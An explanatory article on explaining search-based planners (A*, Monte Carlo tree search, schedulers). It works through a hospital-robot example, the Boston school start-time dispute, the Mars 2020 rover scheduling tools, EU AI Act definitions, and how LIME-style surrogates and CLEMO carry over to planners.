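# Explaining search-based planners: which explanation methods for learned models carry over

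## How planners choose actions and what explanation methods for learned models do

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies planners, programs that work out a course of action before anyone carries it out. A planner starts from a description of the situation and the available actions, then searches possible futures for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Route finders, factory schedulers and chess engines do much the same, and can count as planners for questions of explanation. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (Sarwar, 2026) lists energy grids, self-driving cars, air traffic control and healthcare among the fields that now use planning.

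Most methods for explaining the decisions of AI systems come from work on learned models, which are functions fitted to data, such as neural networks. Daniel Weld and Gagan Bansal, computer scientists at the University of Washington, argued in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018; journal version 2019) that systems based on deep search also need to be intelligible, and that "similar solutions may be applied". Their discussion of search is only two paragraphs long and reports no experiment. They imagine a remote robot whose plan anyone can check while it is short, but which becomes impossible to check once the search behind it grows large. They suggest that explaining one decision at a time should help, as it does with learned models, and that someone will have to find words to summarise a whole branch of a search. Whether any of this works depends on how a planner chooses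 an action, which is rather different from how a neural network makes a prediction.

### Planning tasks and A*

A planning task consists of states, actions, a starting state and a goal. A state is a set of facts, such as where a robot is. An action has preconditions (facts that must hold before it can happen), effects (facts that it changes) and a cost. The domain model is the full written description of the facts, actions and goal. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) represents the actions as a single function, δ: A × S → S × ℝ, which takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the action's cost. A plan is a list of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. Its cost is the sum of its actions' costs, and it is optimal if no other plan costs less.

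Suppose, for example, that a hospital robot holds a parcel at the depot, D, and has to bring it to a ward, W. No corridor connects D and W directly, so the robot must go through junction A or junction B. The action "drive from A to W" has the precondition that the robot is at A, and the effect that it is at W and no longer at A. Driving from D to A has a cost of 2, and from A to W a cost of 3. Driving from D to B has a cost of 3, and from B to W a cost of 4. The route through A therefore has a total cost of 5 and the route through B a total cost of 7, so a planner that minimizes cost returns the route through A.

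Nobody needs a clever algorithm to compare two plans. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of facts (thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion combinations), so a practical planner can look at only a fraction of them and has to choose which. The classic way of choosing is A*, which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968) introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*. For every state n that it meets, A* computes

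f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the cost of the cheapest path found so far from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic, an estimate of what it will still cost to get from n to the goal. The algorithm keeps a list of open states. It takes the one with the smallest f, stops if that state is a goal, and otherwise closes it and adds its successors to the list. If it later finds a cheaper path to a closed state, it opens that state again. Each state carries a pointer to the one before it, and following the pointers back from the goal gives the plan.

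Hart and colleagues illustrated the heuristic with a road map. The distance by air between two cities can never exceed the distance by road, so it is a lower bound on the remaining cost. They proved that with any such lower bound, and with every step costing at least some fixed positive amount, A* ends with a minimum-cost path. The core of the proof is that if A* were about to stop with a path above the minimum cost, some state on a minimum-cost path would still be open, with a correct g and an h that is not too high. The f of that state could not exceed the minimum cost, so it would be lower than the f of the goal A* was about to accept, and A* would have taken that state first.

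For the robot, suppose the straight-line estimates are 4 from D, 2 from A and 3 from B.

| Place | g | h | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| W (through A) | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A* expands D, which puts A on the list at 4 and B at 6. It then expands A, which adds W at 5. Because 5 is less than 6, it takes W next and stops without expanding B.

The search ended without computing the cost of the route through B; it established only that such a route costs at least 6. A nurse who asks "why not through B?" and is told "because that would cost 7" gets a true answer, but the 7 comes from the domain model and was not used in the search. With a heuristic of zero everywhere, A* would have expanded B as well and found the cost of 7, and the plan would have been the same. A heuristic that overestimates can change the plan. For example, an estimate of 6 from A raises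 the estimated total through A to 8, so A* expands B, reaches W at a cost of 7 and returns the longer route. That plan is valid, but the robot takes it because of the heuristic rather than any fact about the corridors.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A* needs a usable heuristic, and for many games nobody could write a good one by hand. The number of possible moves also makes search difficult. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the number of available moves at about 35 in a typical chess position and roughly 180 in Go. Looking four moves ahead in chess therefore means considering about 1.5 million lines of play. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), introduced in 2006, estimates the value of actions by sampling some of these lines. It raised Go programs from average to advanced amateur level, and people have since used it for logistics, scheduling and chemical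 synthesis.

The algorithm repeats four steps until its budget of time or simulations runs out.

1. Selection: it starts at the current state and walks down the part of the tree that it has already stored, choosing an action at each state, until it reaches the edge of that part.
2. Expansion: it adds a new state to the tree, usually just one.
3. Simulation: it plays random actions from there to the end and notes the result.
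4. Backpropagation: it passes the result back up the path and updates the statistics of every action along the way.

The usual rule for the selection step comes from Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. In state s, the algorithm takes the action a with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c·√(ln N(s) / N(s,a))

Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that took action a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to s, and N(s,a) is the number of those visits in which the search took a. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms; √2 is a common first choice when results lie between 0 and 1. The second term is large for actions the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them more. Kocsis and Szepesvári wanted both terms because the search has two conflicting goals. It must keep testing the action that looks best, to estimate its value precisely,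 and keep returning to actions that look poor, in case a few unlucky early samples have hidden a good one.

If a delivery on the hospital map scores 1 minus a tenth of its cost, the route through A scores 0.5 and the route through B scores 0.3. After simulating each route once, the planner uses the third simulation on A. It uses the fourth on B, because B has had only one try, which brings its total to 0.3 + 1.48 = 1.78, against 0.5 + 1.05 = 1.55 for A. After ten simulations, A has six visits and B has four. After a thousand, A has roughly 870 and B has roughly 130.

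A visit count measures how much of the search went into an action, not the probability that the action is right. On this map A is clearly better, but B still got four of the first ten visits. The value estimate, Q, is also easy to misread. Every simulation through A gives the same score here, but in a game each one ends differently, and Q averages over random continuations that no competent player would choose. The average improves as the tree grows, because selection steers later simulations toward better replies.

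Planners also differ in how they choose a move from the search statistics. Kocsis and Szepesvári return the action with the highest average value, while *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) describes the action with the most visits as the usual choice. The two rules usually pick the same action, but they can differ when a little-tried action has a high average by luck. The correct explanation of the move then depends on which rule the planner uses, and few users will know that.

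The guarantees are also weaker than those of A*. For tasks with a fixed horizon, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows, but real searches stop early, so they can still choose a wrong action. In tests on artificial game trees, the algorithm found the correct move after examining about as many positions as alpha-beta search, the older standard method for games, and could be faster if a small error rate was acceptable. Because the tree grows mostly where results look promising, it holds the least evidence about moves that looked unpromising, which are the ones a puzzled user is likely to ask about.

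### What a learned model lacks, and what intelligible means

Suppose the hospital had instead trained a neural network on past deliveries. It might take the hour, the load and the corridor traffic as inputs, and output "A" or "B". It might choose as well as the planner does, but it would contain no statement that the corridor from A to W costs 3, or that a robot has to be at A before it can leave A. It would contain a great many weights, and nobody would know what most of them stand for. The network therefore has no corridor cost that someone could change, whereas the planner's domain model does. If someone raises that cost from 3 to 6 and runs the planner again, the route through A comes to 8 and the planner switches to B.

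So planners may be easier to explain than learned models. The organisers of the main workshop on explainable planning, whom Chakraborti and colleagues quote, call approaches with an explicit domain model "arguably better suited" to explanation than black-box learning. That seems right in that people can look up the domain model, but it is less clear that they can follow how the planner used it to choose an action. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page or two, but reading them does not explain why an engine gave up its bishop.

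Weld and Bansal consider a system interpretable if a person can predict how a change to the input would change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. This test applies to both planners and learned models. An earlier proposal required only that a person could predict the system's output for a given input. The prediction part of Weld and Bansal's test is easier to pass, because anyone who can predict every output can also predict the effect of a change, but not always the other way around. A simple linear function does well on their test, because the weight on each input shows how changing that input would change the output.

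Anyone who has seen the map can pass the test for the robot too. They can predict that adding 1 to the cost of driving from A to W won't change the plan, but adding more than 2 will make the robot go through B. The example also shows a weakness in the test, at least for planners. A planner's output stays the same over a wide range of inputs and then changes abruptly. In a task with ten thousand facts, most single changes would leave the plan as it was, so a user who always predicted "no change" could be right nearly every time without understanding anything. The test should check whether the user can tell which few changes would alter the plan.

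Weld and Bansal see two ways to meet their standard. One is to use a system that is interpretable to begin with. Their main example is a type of learned model that adds up one curve for each input feature and one surface for some pairs of features:

y = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted such a function to hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia. The curve for asthma showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, probably because asthma patients with pneumonia had received fast, aggressive treatment. This result would alarm a doctor, who could set the asthma term to zero because it was visible. The planning counterpart is a short plan over a small domain model, where a wrong corridor cost would be just as visible.

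The other way is to keep the complex system and map it to a simpler one that people can understand. Weld and Bansal put deep look-ahead search in this category along with neural networks. An explanation should be easy to understand and faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision, but these aims nearly always conflict. A complete trace of a large network or search is too long to read, and any shortened version leaves out something that may have mattered.

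Their remedy is to make explanation a conversation, in which users can ask for more detail or a different comparison until they are satisfied. This probably helps, but users can be satisfied and still be wrong. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Derek Koehler, who found that merely giving people an explanation for a proposition makes them think it more likely to be true.

### Plan, domain model and search

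Before explaining a planner's choice, one has to decide what the explanation must be faithful to. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish explanations of the plan, the domain model and the algorithm, and *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same division. An explanation of the plan describes its shape and the role of its parts, for example that the robot drives to A because it can only enter the last corridor from there. An explanation in terms of the domain model points to the facts and costs that make the plan a good one, such as a cost of 5 against 7. An explanation of the algorithm reports what the search did, for example that it never expanded B because B already had a value of 6.

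Much of the literature explains plans without describing the search. As Chakraborti and colleagues point out, anyone who has the domain model can check a plan's properties without knowing how the planner found it. This eases the conflict between making explanations easy to understand and making them faithful. "The route through A costs 5 and the route through B costs 7" is short, exact and checkable, and no simple account of a neural network is all three. But such an explanation mainly justifies the result. If a faulty heuristic led to a bad plan, only an account of how the planner reached that plan will reveal the fault.

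In their scheme, explanations of the algorithm are useful only to the people who write planning algorithms. That fits A* with a sound heuristic, but it fits MCTS badly. A Go player already knows the rules and can see the move, so only the search is left to explain. *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) accordingly proposes answering users' questions from the visit counts, value estimates and transitions recorded in the search tree.

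A question about any of these usually implies a comparison. Tim Miller, whose survey of psychological research Weld and Bansal rely on, describes explanations as answers to "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. People often leave the foil unspoken. If someone asks why an image classifier labelled a bird an indigo bunting, its blue colour is a good answer when the foil is a chickadee but useless when the foil is a pair of denim trousers. For planners, Chakraborti and colleagues treat the foil as another plan or a set of plans. Someone who asks why an action is missing, for example, has in mind every plan that contains it. By their account, a good explanation must let the person verify that the planner would not return the foil, or that the foil is no better than the plan it did return. If the nurse asks "why through A?" and the foil is "through B", the two routes'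 total costs are enough. If the nurse meant "why now and not after the shift change?", the corridor costs are irrelevant, and a domain model with no facts about time could not supply an answer.

Researchers have brought some explanation methods over from learned models and developed others for planners.

- A surrogate is a simple function that someone fits to imitate the complex system, usually near one case, and shows to the user in its place, as the LIME method does for classifiers.
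- Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output, often using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain.
- A counterfactual explanation names a small change that would have altered the decision, which for the robot could be a cost above 5 between A and W.
- A contrastive explanation sets the choice beside its foil, and with a planner one can produce the foil by planning again under the user's restriction.
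- Concept-based methods describe a decision through properties that people have a word for, such as a texture in an image or a dead end on a map.
- Model reconciliation corrects the user's mistaken beliefs about the domain model until the plan makes sense to them.
- Methods that use the planner's own record draw on the search tree, or on a certificate, a proof that a separate program can check, for example that no plan exists.

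## Why a correct plan can still need explaining

When A* routes the hospital robot through junction A, its optimality proof guarantees that no route on the map costs less, but not that the map is right. Suppose cleaners mop the corridor from A to W at noon and the robot's wheels slip on wet floors. The domain model gives that corridor a cost of 3 at every hour, so the planner still returns the route through A at noon, and that route is still optimal under the model.

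Weld and Bansal argue for intelligible planners largely because of this problem. They accept that some planning algorithms come with proofs, but descriptions of actions are usually approximations, and nobody can trust a proof that may start from false premises. Goals are incomplete too. The hospital, for example, asked for the cheapest delivery but did not think to add that the robot should keep clear of trolleys on their way to surgery. Weld and Bansal warn that when unspoken assumptions like these are wrong, "a formally correct plan may still be disastrous".

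An explanation can expose a wrong premise only if it includes the premise. A nurse who is told that "driving from A to W costs 3" can reply that it costs much more at noon, but if she is told only that "this route is optimal", she has no premise to dispute. Omissions are harder to catch. This domain model leaves out trolleys, so no explanation drawn from it will mention them, and somebody has to notice that they are missing.

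People also have reasons to ask for an explanation when a plan's premises are correct. A long plan, like that of Weld and Bansal's remote robot, may be correct but too long to check. An expert who would have acted differently needs to know whether the planner found something she missed or lacks information she has. Others want a different result, and Weld and Bansal expect people who understand why a system did something they didn't want to give better instructions next time.

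*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) describes a planner that reversed the current through a transformer in an electricity network early in the afternoon, when nothing seemed to call for it. The planner did this so that the network could meet the evening peak without exceeding its thermal limits. By evening, demand would be too high for the network to be reconfigured, so the planner made the change while the load was light. An engineer who looked only at the afternoon could easily think the step was a mistake.

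### The view that planners are already transparent

Fox and colleagues think planners are easier to explain than neural networks. When DARPA, the American defence research agency, had just launched a programme on explainable AI that mainly concerned machine learning, they argued that planning was "well placed" to meet the same needs.

Fox and colleagues' main argument is that people write domain models separately from planners. They quote planning researcher Drew McDermott's maxim that a domain model should contain "axioms, not advice", meaning that it should describe what can happen and leave the planner to decide what to do. A hospital manager can therefore write or read a domain model without knowing how the search works. Fox and colleagues add that most planners make each choice by a fixed, repeatable rule, and that carrying out a plan leaves a record of observations and actions that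 people can consult later.

Repeatability seems the weaker point. A trained neural network also usually gives the same output for the same input, and MCTS may choose differently on two runs because it relies on random samples.

In the same paper, Fox and colleagues concede that planners are transparent in the sense that their programmers understand how they reach decisions, but users lack that understanding. Many planners choose actions by estimating the distance to the goal from a "relaxed" plan, typically one worked out as if actions never undid anything. Fox and colleagues consider even these terms unsuitable for explaining the process to a person, and they don't accept a bare comparison of the estimates, called heuristic values, as an explanation. They also reject "Because it got me closer to the goal", since the user had already assumed that. They add that the results of linear programming,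 a standard optimisation method, are hard to explain without an appeal to authority, even though its theory is thoroughly understood.

So the claim holds for the domain model and mostly fails for the search, and someone still has to build the explanation.

### Six questions about a plan

Fox and colleagues list six questions that an explainable planner should be able to answer.

1. "Why did you do that?" In a long plan, the user may only need to hear which later action this one makes possible, as with the transformer. In a short plan that link is obvious, and the user probably has an alternative in mind.
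2. "Why didn't you do something else?" The answer has to show that the alternative leads to no valid plan, or to one that is no better.
3. "Why is your proposal more efficient, safe or cheap than mine?" Here the user names a measure, which may not be the one the planner used. Several planners of the time could minimise total duration and almost none could minimise anything else, so a user who cared about money might be judging the plan by a standard that had played no part in the search. Fox and colleagues suggest scoring both plans on the user's measure with a separate checking program.
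4. "Why can't you do that?" If the action's preconditions don't hold, the answer is easy. If the action is possible but would put the goal out of reach, the answer needs a proof that no plan exists from there, and turning such a proof into a short argument is extremely hard.
5. "Why do I need to replan at this point?" The answer names a fact that the rest of the plan depended on and that has turned out false.
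6. "Why do I not need to replan at this point?" Something unexpected has happened, such as a current slowing an underwater vehicle, and the answer has to show why the plan still works.

An underwater vehicle's inspection mission illustrates the fifth question. At time 215 in its plan, while examining one point, the vehicle observed that no path connected two places it was due to travel between at time 401. The control software kept a list of the fixed facts that the planned actions relied on, including that connection, so it could immediately report which later action would fail and why.

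The first four questions take the domain model as given. A user can ask why the robot prefers A to B, but not whether the corridor is really passable. Only the last two questions deal with wrong premises, and they arise once the plan is running and observations have begun to contradict it. That may be soon enough for a planner that controls a robot with good sensors. It may be too late for one that produces a school timetable, where the first evidence of a mistake may be complaints from parents.

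### What experts want explained

Three researchers came up with the six questions by thinking about the problem. In *How experts explain motion planner output*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues asked a wider group of 29 people, mostly doctoral students, postdocs and faculty, with a median of four years' experience in motion planning. Motion planning works out how a robot should move its body and joints to get from one position to another without hitting anything.

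They wanted explanations of five things: why the planner failed, why it chose an unexpected motion, why it took so long, why the cost was not lower, and why two constraints conflicted. The list by Fox and colleagues does not include computation time.

When asked in the questionnaire for typical causes of failure or odd motion, the experts mostly cited the method, for example a poor starting guess or a badly set parameter. When asked which explanations would be useful, many cited the problem being solved, for example an object that was too far away or a room that was too cluttered, even though they understood the algorithms well.

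Brandão and colleagues then showed them four explanations that a program had generated. One was that the planner had returned a poor path because its time budget was small, and that it would have found the better path with more than 30 seconds. Three participants objected that running out of time was a symptom, and that the explanation should identify what made the better path slow to find. Another was that the robot could not satisfy its limits on speed, target position and collision together, but would have succeeded without the speed limit and with the target moved 0.15 metres. Again, three participants wanted to know why the constraints conflicted. A third was that the planner had failed because of its starting guess. Most of the criticism was that a planner able to work this out should have tried another guess instead of failing.

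Seven of the 29 experts asked for explanations that would tell them what to change. The study measured what they said they wanted, and most of them had debugging in mind. It can't show whether such explanations would help them, let alone non-experts.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public schools had a plan of this kind, which affected families. In *From School Buses to Start Times*, Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin (2019) describe the optimiser they built at MIT to choose start times for 125 schools. It tried to improve a weighted average of the district's aims: to start high schools after 8:00, finish elementary schools before 4:00, give priority to schools with many special-needs pupils, put savings on buses into classrooms, and do all of this equitably.

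The optimiser worked by local search. It took a set of start times, picked a few schools at random, found the best times for those while holding the rest fixed, and repeated this until nothing improved. Bertsimas and colleagues call the method interpretable because, even if it adjusts only one school at a time, it stops at a timetable that no change to a single school can improve. The district could therefore have told a parent who wanted a later start at one school that moving that school alone would not raise the total score.

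The plan did well by its own aims. The share of high school students starting before 8:00 would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 from 33% to 15%. But it would have changed 84% of school start times, as the law professor Ellen Goodman recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019). Some elementary schools would have moved their start from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition, and parents came to a school committee meeting with signs such as "Families over algorithms". Two civil rights organisations also opposed the plan because poorer households would find it hardest to adjust, even though it spread the popular start times almost equally across racial groups.

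The district dropped the new start times on 22 December 2017. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) reports that the superintendent wrote to families that the changes had "caused a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". This closely resembles Weld and Bansal's incomplete goal. None of the main aims measured how far a school's start time would move, so a jump of more than two hours carried no penalty of its own. Bertsimas and colleagues write that the district delayed the plan in order to adjust the weights and constraints. *Optimized school bus routing helps school districts design better policies*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, later confirmed that the start times had not changed, though a policy of setting measurable aims for them remained in place.

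Joichi Ito, then a professor at MIT, thought that people would have agreed the new schedule was better on the whole if they had understood what the algorithm was optimising for. Goodman considers this possible, but also thinks that too many families may have found the change unacceptable however well it was explained. I think the second view is more likely to be right about those who lost most.

 They would have understood the trade-off and still faced a 7:15 start.

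Above all, families lacked a way to act on an explanation. *BPS Reschedules Start Times, Parents Push Back* (Larkin, 2017) reports that the district suggested after-school programmes, letters to employers and transfers to other schools, but offered no way to have the computer reconsider a single school's time. Goodman proposes a "due process tool" that would show how a change for one school or neighbourhood would affect everyone else. The optimiser was fast enough to make such a tool plausible, but the district had never asked for one.

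### Scheduling the Mars 2020 rover

Before its Perseverance rover landed, NASA's Mars 2020 mission was already planning how to explain automatically generated schedules. On earlier rover missions, with one exception, people had built each schedule by hand. In *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020) describe a scheduler called Copilot and a companion tool, Crosscheck, which explains why Copilot left an activity out. They considered omissions the difficult case because a user who sees an activity at a bad time can work out from the schedule which constraint is missing, but can't do this for an activity that doesn't appear.

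Copilot takes activities in order of priority, looks for a time for each, and never moves one that it has placed. The team chose this design because the rover's computer is too slow to revise earlier choices, and they wanted the scheduler on Earth to behave like the one that would later run on Mars. Copilot can therefore leave out an activity that would have fit in a different arrangement.

Crosscheck first finds the point in the priority order where the failed activity stops fitting. If the 40th activity failed, it reruns the scheduler with that activity and only the first 20. If the activity now fits, Crosscheck tries a longer list, and if not, a shorter one, so about six runs are enough. It then works out which times each constraint allows and combines the constraints in pairs, then in threes, until it finds the smallest sets that leave no possible time. In realistic plans, these sets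 never contained more than three constraints. For example, one activity needed the drill stowed, but no earlier activity stowed it. The user could add an activity that stowed the drill, or arrange for the rover to start the day with it stowed.

Energy shortages have no single cause, so Crosscheck lists all earlier activities by how much energy they used. Agrawal and colleagues admit that this list can mislead. Activities that ran before the battery was last full did not contribute to the shortage, but the list included them anyway.

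In weekly tests, the science planners could usually tell from Crosscheck's notes what they had to change. But they found some terms unfamiliar, and they couldn't follow everything on the screen until they knew that Copilot works in priority order. This suggests that people who don't write planning algorithms also need explanations of them. Agrawal and colleagues report no comparison with planners who worked without Crosscheck, so the evidence that it helps comes from this feedback.

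The rover's own planner took over in October 2023 and revises the schedule about 16 times a day. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a diagnostic program that reruns the planner's code from the conditions recorded on Mars and shows every step. This is the repeatability that Fox and colleagues had in mind, and it is useful here, at least to engineers.

Explanation was only part of how the planner gained acceptance. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Planner on Mars2020*, say that agreeing on the new process and earning trust was "often harder than the actual development work". Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, describes training for more than 150 staff and a cautious start in which the planner could shift or stretch activities but not reorder them. He says trust came once operators were used to the constraints, developers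 had checked how their tools encoded them, and the mission was saving time and energy. Chien (2026), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, reports that the planner had run the rover for over 700 Martian days by December 2025.

### Whether the law counts a planner as AI

Chien calls the rover's planner "a search-based AI system", but a similar program might not count as an AI system under European law. The European Union's AI Act applies only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, which the European Commission interpreted in its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (February 2025).

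Planners seem to fit both what the European Commission counts as AI and what it excludes. The law firm Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI, and describes them as drawing inferences from encoded knowledge or a symbolic representation of the task. A planner's domain model is such a representation. But Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission adopted guidelines defining Artificial Intelligence systems* records that the Commission excludes "classical heuristic systems", and A* is a classical algorithm that depends on a heuristic.

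The Commission also excludes systems for improving mathematical optimisation, but lawyers describe the exclusion differently. The National Law Review takes it to cover tools used purely to improve computational performance, so it would not cover a program that decides when schools open. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on the definition of AI systems* says the systems are excluded because they do not go beyond "basic data processing", which is an odd description of a search through a vast number of timetables. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, from the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, points out that the Commission accepts elsewhere in the guidelines that an AI system's objective may be to optimise a cost function. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission expects to update them.

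Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them and rely on high-risk AI systems. The right does not cover systems outside the Act's definition of an AI system. If a regulator classed a staff scheduler as a classical heuristic system, the employees it scheduled could not use Article 86, while employees scheduled by a neural network might be able to, even if the schedules affected both groups in the same way.

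Weld and Bansal relied on an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, which they read as giving citizens a right to an explanation. Lawyers have disputed how far that right goes. The regulation's rules on automated decisions apply whether or not the software counts as AI, but they cover only decisions about individuals that a machine makes without real human involvement. A timetable like Boston's, which officials approve for whole schools, would probably fall outside those rules as well.

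## Approximating a planner with a simpler model

A hospital that wants to explain its planner could start with LIME, one of the most widely used methods for explaining learned models. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it. LIME uses only a system's inputs and outputs to build a surrogate, a simple model that it shows the user in place of the system. In principle, it therefore works on a planner as well as on a neural network.

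### How LIME works

LIME describes each input using features people can understand. For a text, a feature might be whether a word is present, and for an image, whether a patch of pixels is visible or greyed out. The developer has to supply these features, as Weld and Bansal point out. LIME then takes four steps.

1. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words.
2. It runs the system on each copy and records the output.
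3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
4. It fits a simple function, usually a weighted sum of a few features, to the recorded outputs.

The fit in the last step minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where π(z) = exp(−D(x,z)²/σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written in the understandable features. The system's output is f(z), and the surrogate's is g(z′). D measures the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, and in the original version it rules out any surrogate with more than a set number of features.

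Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Before seeing any explanations, 10 of 27 people trusted it, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the image patches that LIME highlighted as important, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. An approximate explanation can therefore still reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant feature. But they also warn that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear surrogate.

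### The robot's two routes

A planner's input is the task. Altering it involves changing a cost, a capacity or a fact, and the planner must then solve a new task.

On the hospital map, let c be the cost of driving from A to W, currently 3. The lowest cost is min(2 + c, 7), where 7 is the cost of going through B, so the plan switches from A to B when c passes 5. Suppose someone samples c evenly from some range, runs the planner on each value, and fits a straight line to the lowest costs, weighting all samples equally for simplicity. The fitted line depends on the range.

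| Values of c sampled | Fitted line | Cost at c = 3 | Cost at c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 2 + c | 5 | 12 |
| 0 to 10 | 3.25 + 0.5c | 4.75 | 8.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 4.8 + 0.16c | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| True answer | min(2 + c, 7) | 5 | 7 |

The narrow range gives a line that is exactly right near the present cost, but none of its samples reaches the switch. If c rose to 10, a nurse who relied on this line would expect a delivery to cost 12, but the robot would go through B for 7. The wider ranges include the switch, but the line averages over it. A slope of 0.5 is wrong for every value of c, because the true slope is 1 below the switch and 0 above it.

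The nurse probably cares more about the route than about its cost, and the route is harder to approximate. In the narrow range, the robot always goes through A, so the surrogate gives c a weight of zero, which wrongly suggests that the corridor's cost doesn't affect the route. Between 0 and 10, a line fitted to the route (1 for A, 0 for B) is 1.25 − 0.15c. This implies that each extra unit of cost makes the robot 15 percentage points less likely to go through A, when actually the first two extra units have no effect and any further increase switches the route to B.

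LIME's weights don't solve this, because someone still has to choose σ, which does the same job as the range. LIME has this trouble with learned models too. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) lists unstable explanations and poor local fit among its known problems, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) notes that the choice of sampling, weights and surrogate can all affect the result. But a classifier usually outputs a probability that changes gradually, so a small enough σ at least gives the right local slope. For almost every input, a small enough change leaves a planner's choice of route the same, so a small σ gives a slope of zero.

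### Making the explanation obey the constraints

A plan has many parts, and a surrogate that predicts each part separately can contradict itself. At c = 3, the lines fitted between 0 and 10 predict a lowest cost of 4.75. They also predict 80% of route A and 20% of route B, a mix that would cost 5.4. At c = 10, they predict minus 25% of route A.

Otto, Kurtz and Birbil (2025), in *Coherent Local Explanations for Mathematical Optimization*, propose a version of LIME, called CLEMO, that discourages such contradictions. Let θ stand for the numbers that define a task, x for a plan, f(x; θ) for the plan's cost, and X(θ) for the set of plans that satisfy the constraints. The surrogate predicts both a cost, g_f(θ), and a plan, g_x(θ). Otto and colleagues call it coherent for a task if

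f(g_x(θ); θ) = g_f(θ)

g_x(θ) ∈ X(θ)

The first condition is that the predicted cost equals the cost of the predicted plan. The second is that the predicted plan satisfies the constraints.

They show how easily separate fits break the second condition, using a problem with only two variables: maximise x₁ + x₂, subject to 4x₁ + 4.1x₂ ≤ 10 and x₁, x₂ ≥ 0. They treat the coefficient 4.1, written here as a, as uncertain. From a few samples, they fit x₁ ≈ 0.11a and x₂ ≈ 0.59a. At a = 4.1, these lines give x₁ ≈ 0.45 and x₂ ≈ 2.42, which would use about 11.7 units when only 10 are available, an excess of more than 17%.

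The true solution when a = 4.1 is x₁ = 2.5 and x₂ = 0, because x₁ uses slightly less of the limit per unit. When a falls below 4, x₂ becomes the better choice and x₁ jumps to zero. The fitted lines mix these two solutions, much as the robot's lines mixed two routes.

CLEMO samples tasks near the present one, runs the solver on each, and chooses the surrogate that minimises

Σ wᵢ·(‖g(θᵢ) − h(θᵢ)‖² + R(θᵢ))

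R(θ) = λ₁·(g_f(θ) − f(g_x(θ); θ))² + λ₂·δ(g_x(θ), X(θ))

h(θᵢ) is what the solver returned for sample i, both plan and cost, and wᵢ is a closeness weight like LIME's. R, the regulariser, is a penalty for incoherence. Its first term grows with the gap between the predicted cost and the cost of the predicted plan. In its second term, δ adds up the amounts by which the predicted plan breaks each constraint. The two λs set how much each term counts. Otto and colleagues use a penalty instead of a strict requirement because there may be no simple function that meets both conditions on every sample.

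The penalty requires written constraints. A planner's domain model already contains them, so the penalty can be used to check a planner's surrogate, though not the surrogates of most learned models. This check doesn't require access to the solver's internals.

Part of the penalty is unnecessary when the cost formula is linear and fixed and only the constraints vary. Otto and colleagues prove that separately fitted least-squares lines then meet the first condition automatically. The two-variable problem is of this kind, so its lines violate only the second condition.

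A coherent surrogate can still be inaccurate. On the robot's map, a surrogate that always predicted route B at a cost of 7 would be coherent but wrong whenever c was below 5.

### How much CLEMO improved

Otto and colleagues compared CLEMO with a LIME-type baseline that fits each part of the solution separately. The figures below measure incoherence, so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row.

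| Test | Cost: baseline | Cost: CLEMO | Constraints: baseline | Constraints: CLEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 112.52 | 6.91 | 54.55 | 21.08 |
| Knapsack, uncorrelated items | 0.24 | 0.08 | 5.49 | 0.01 |
| Vehicle routing | 12.35 | 11.77 | 802.55 | 780.26 |

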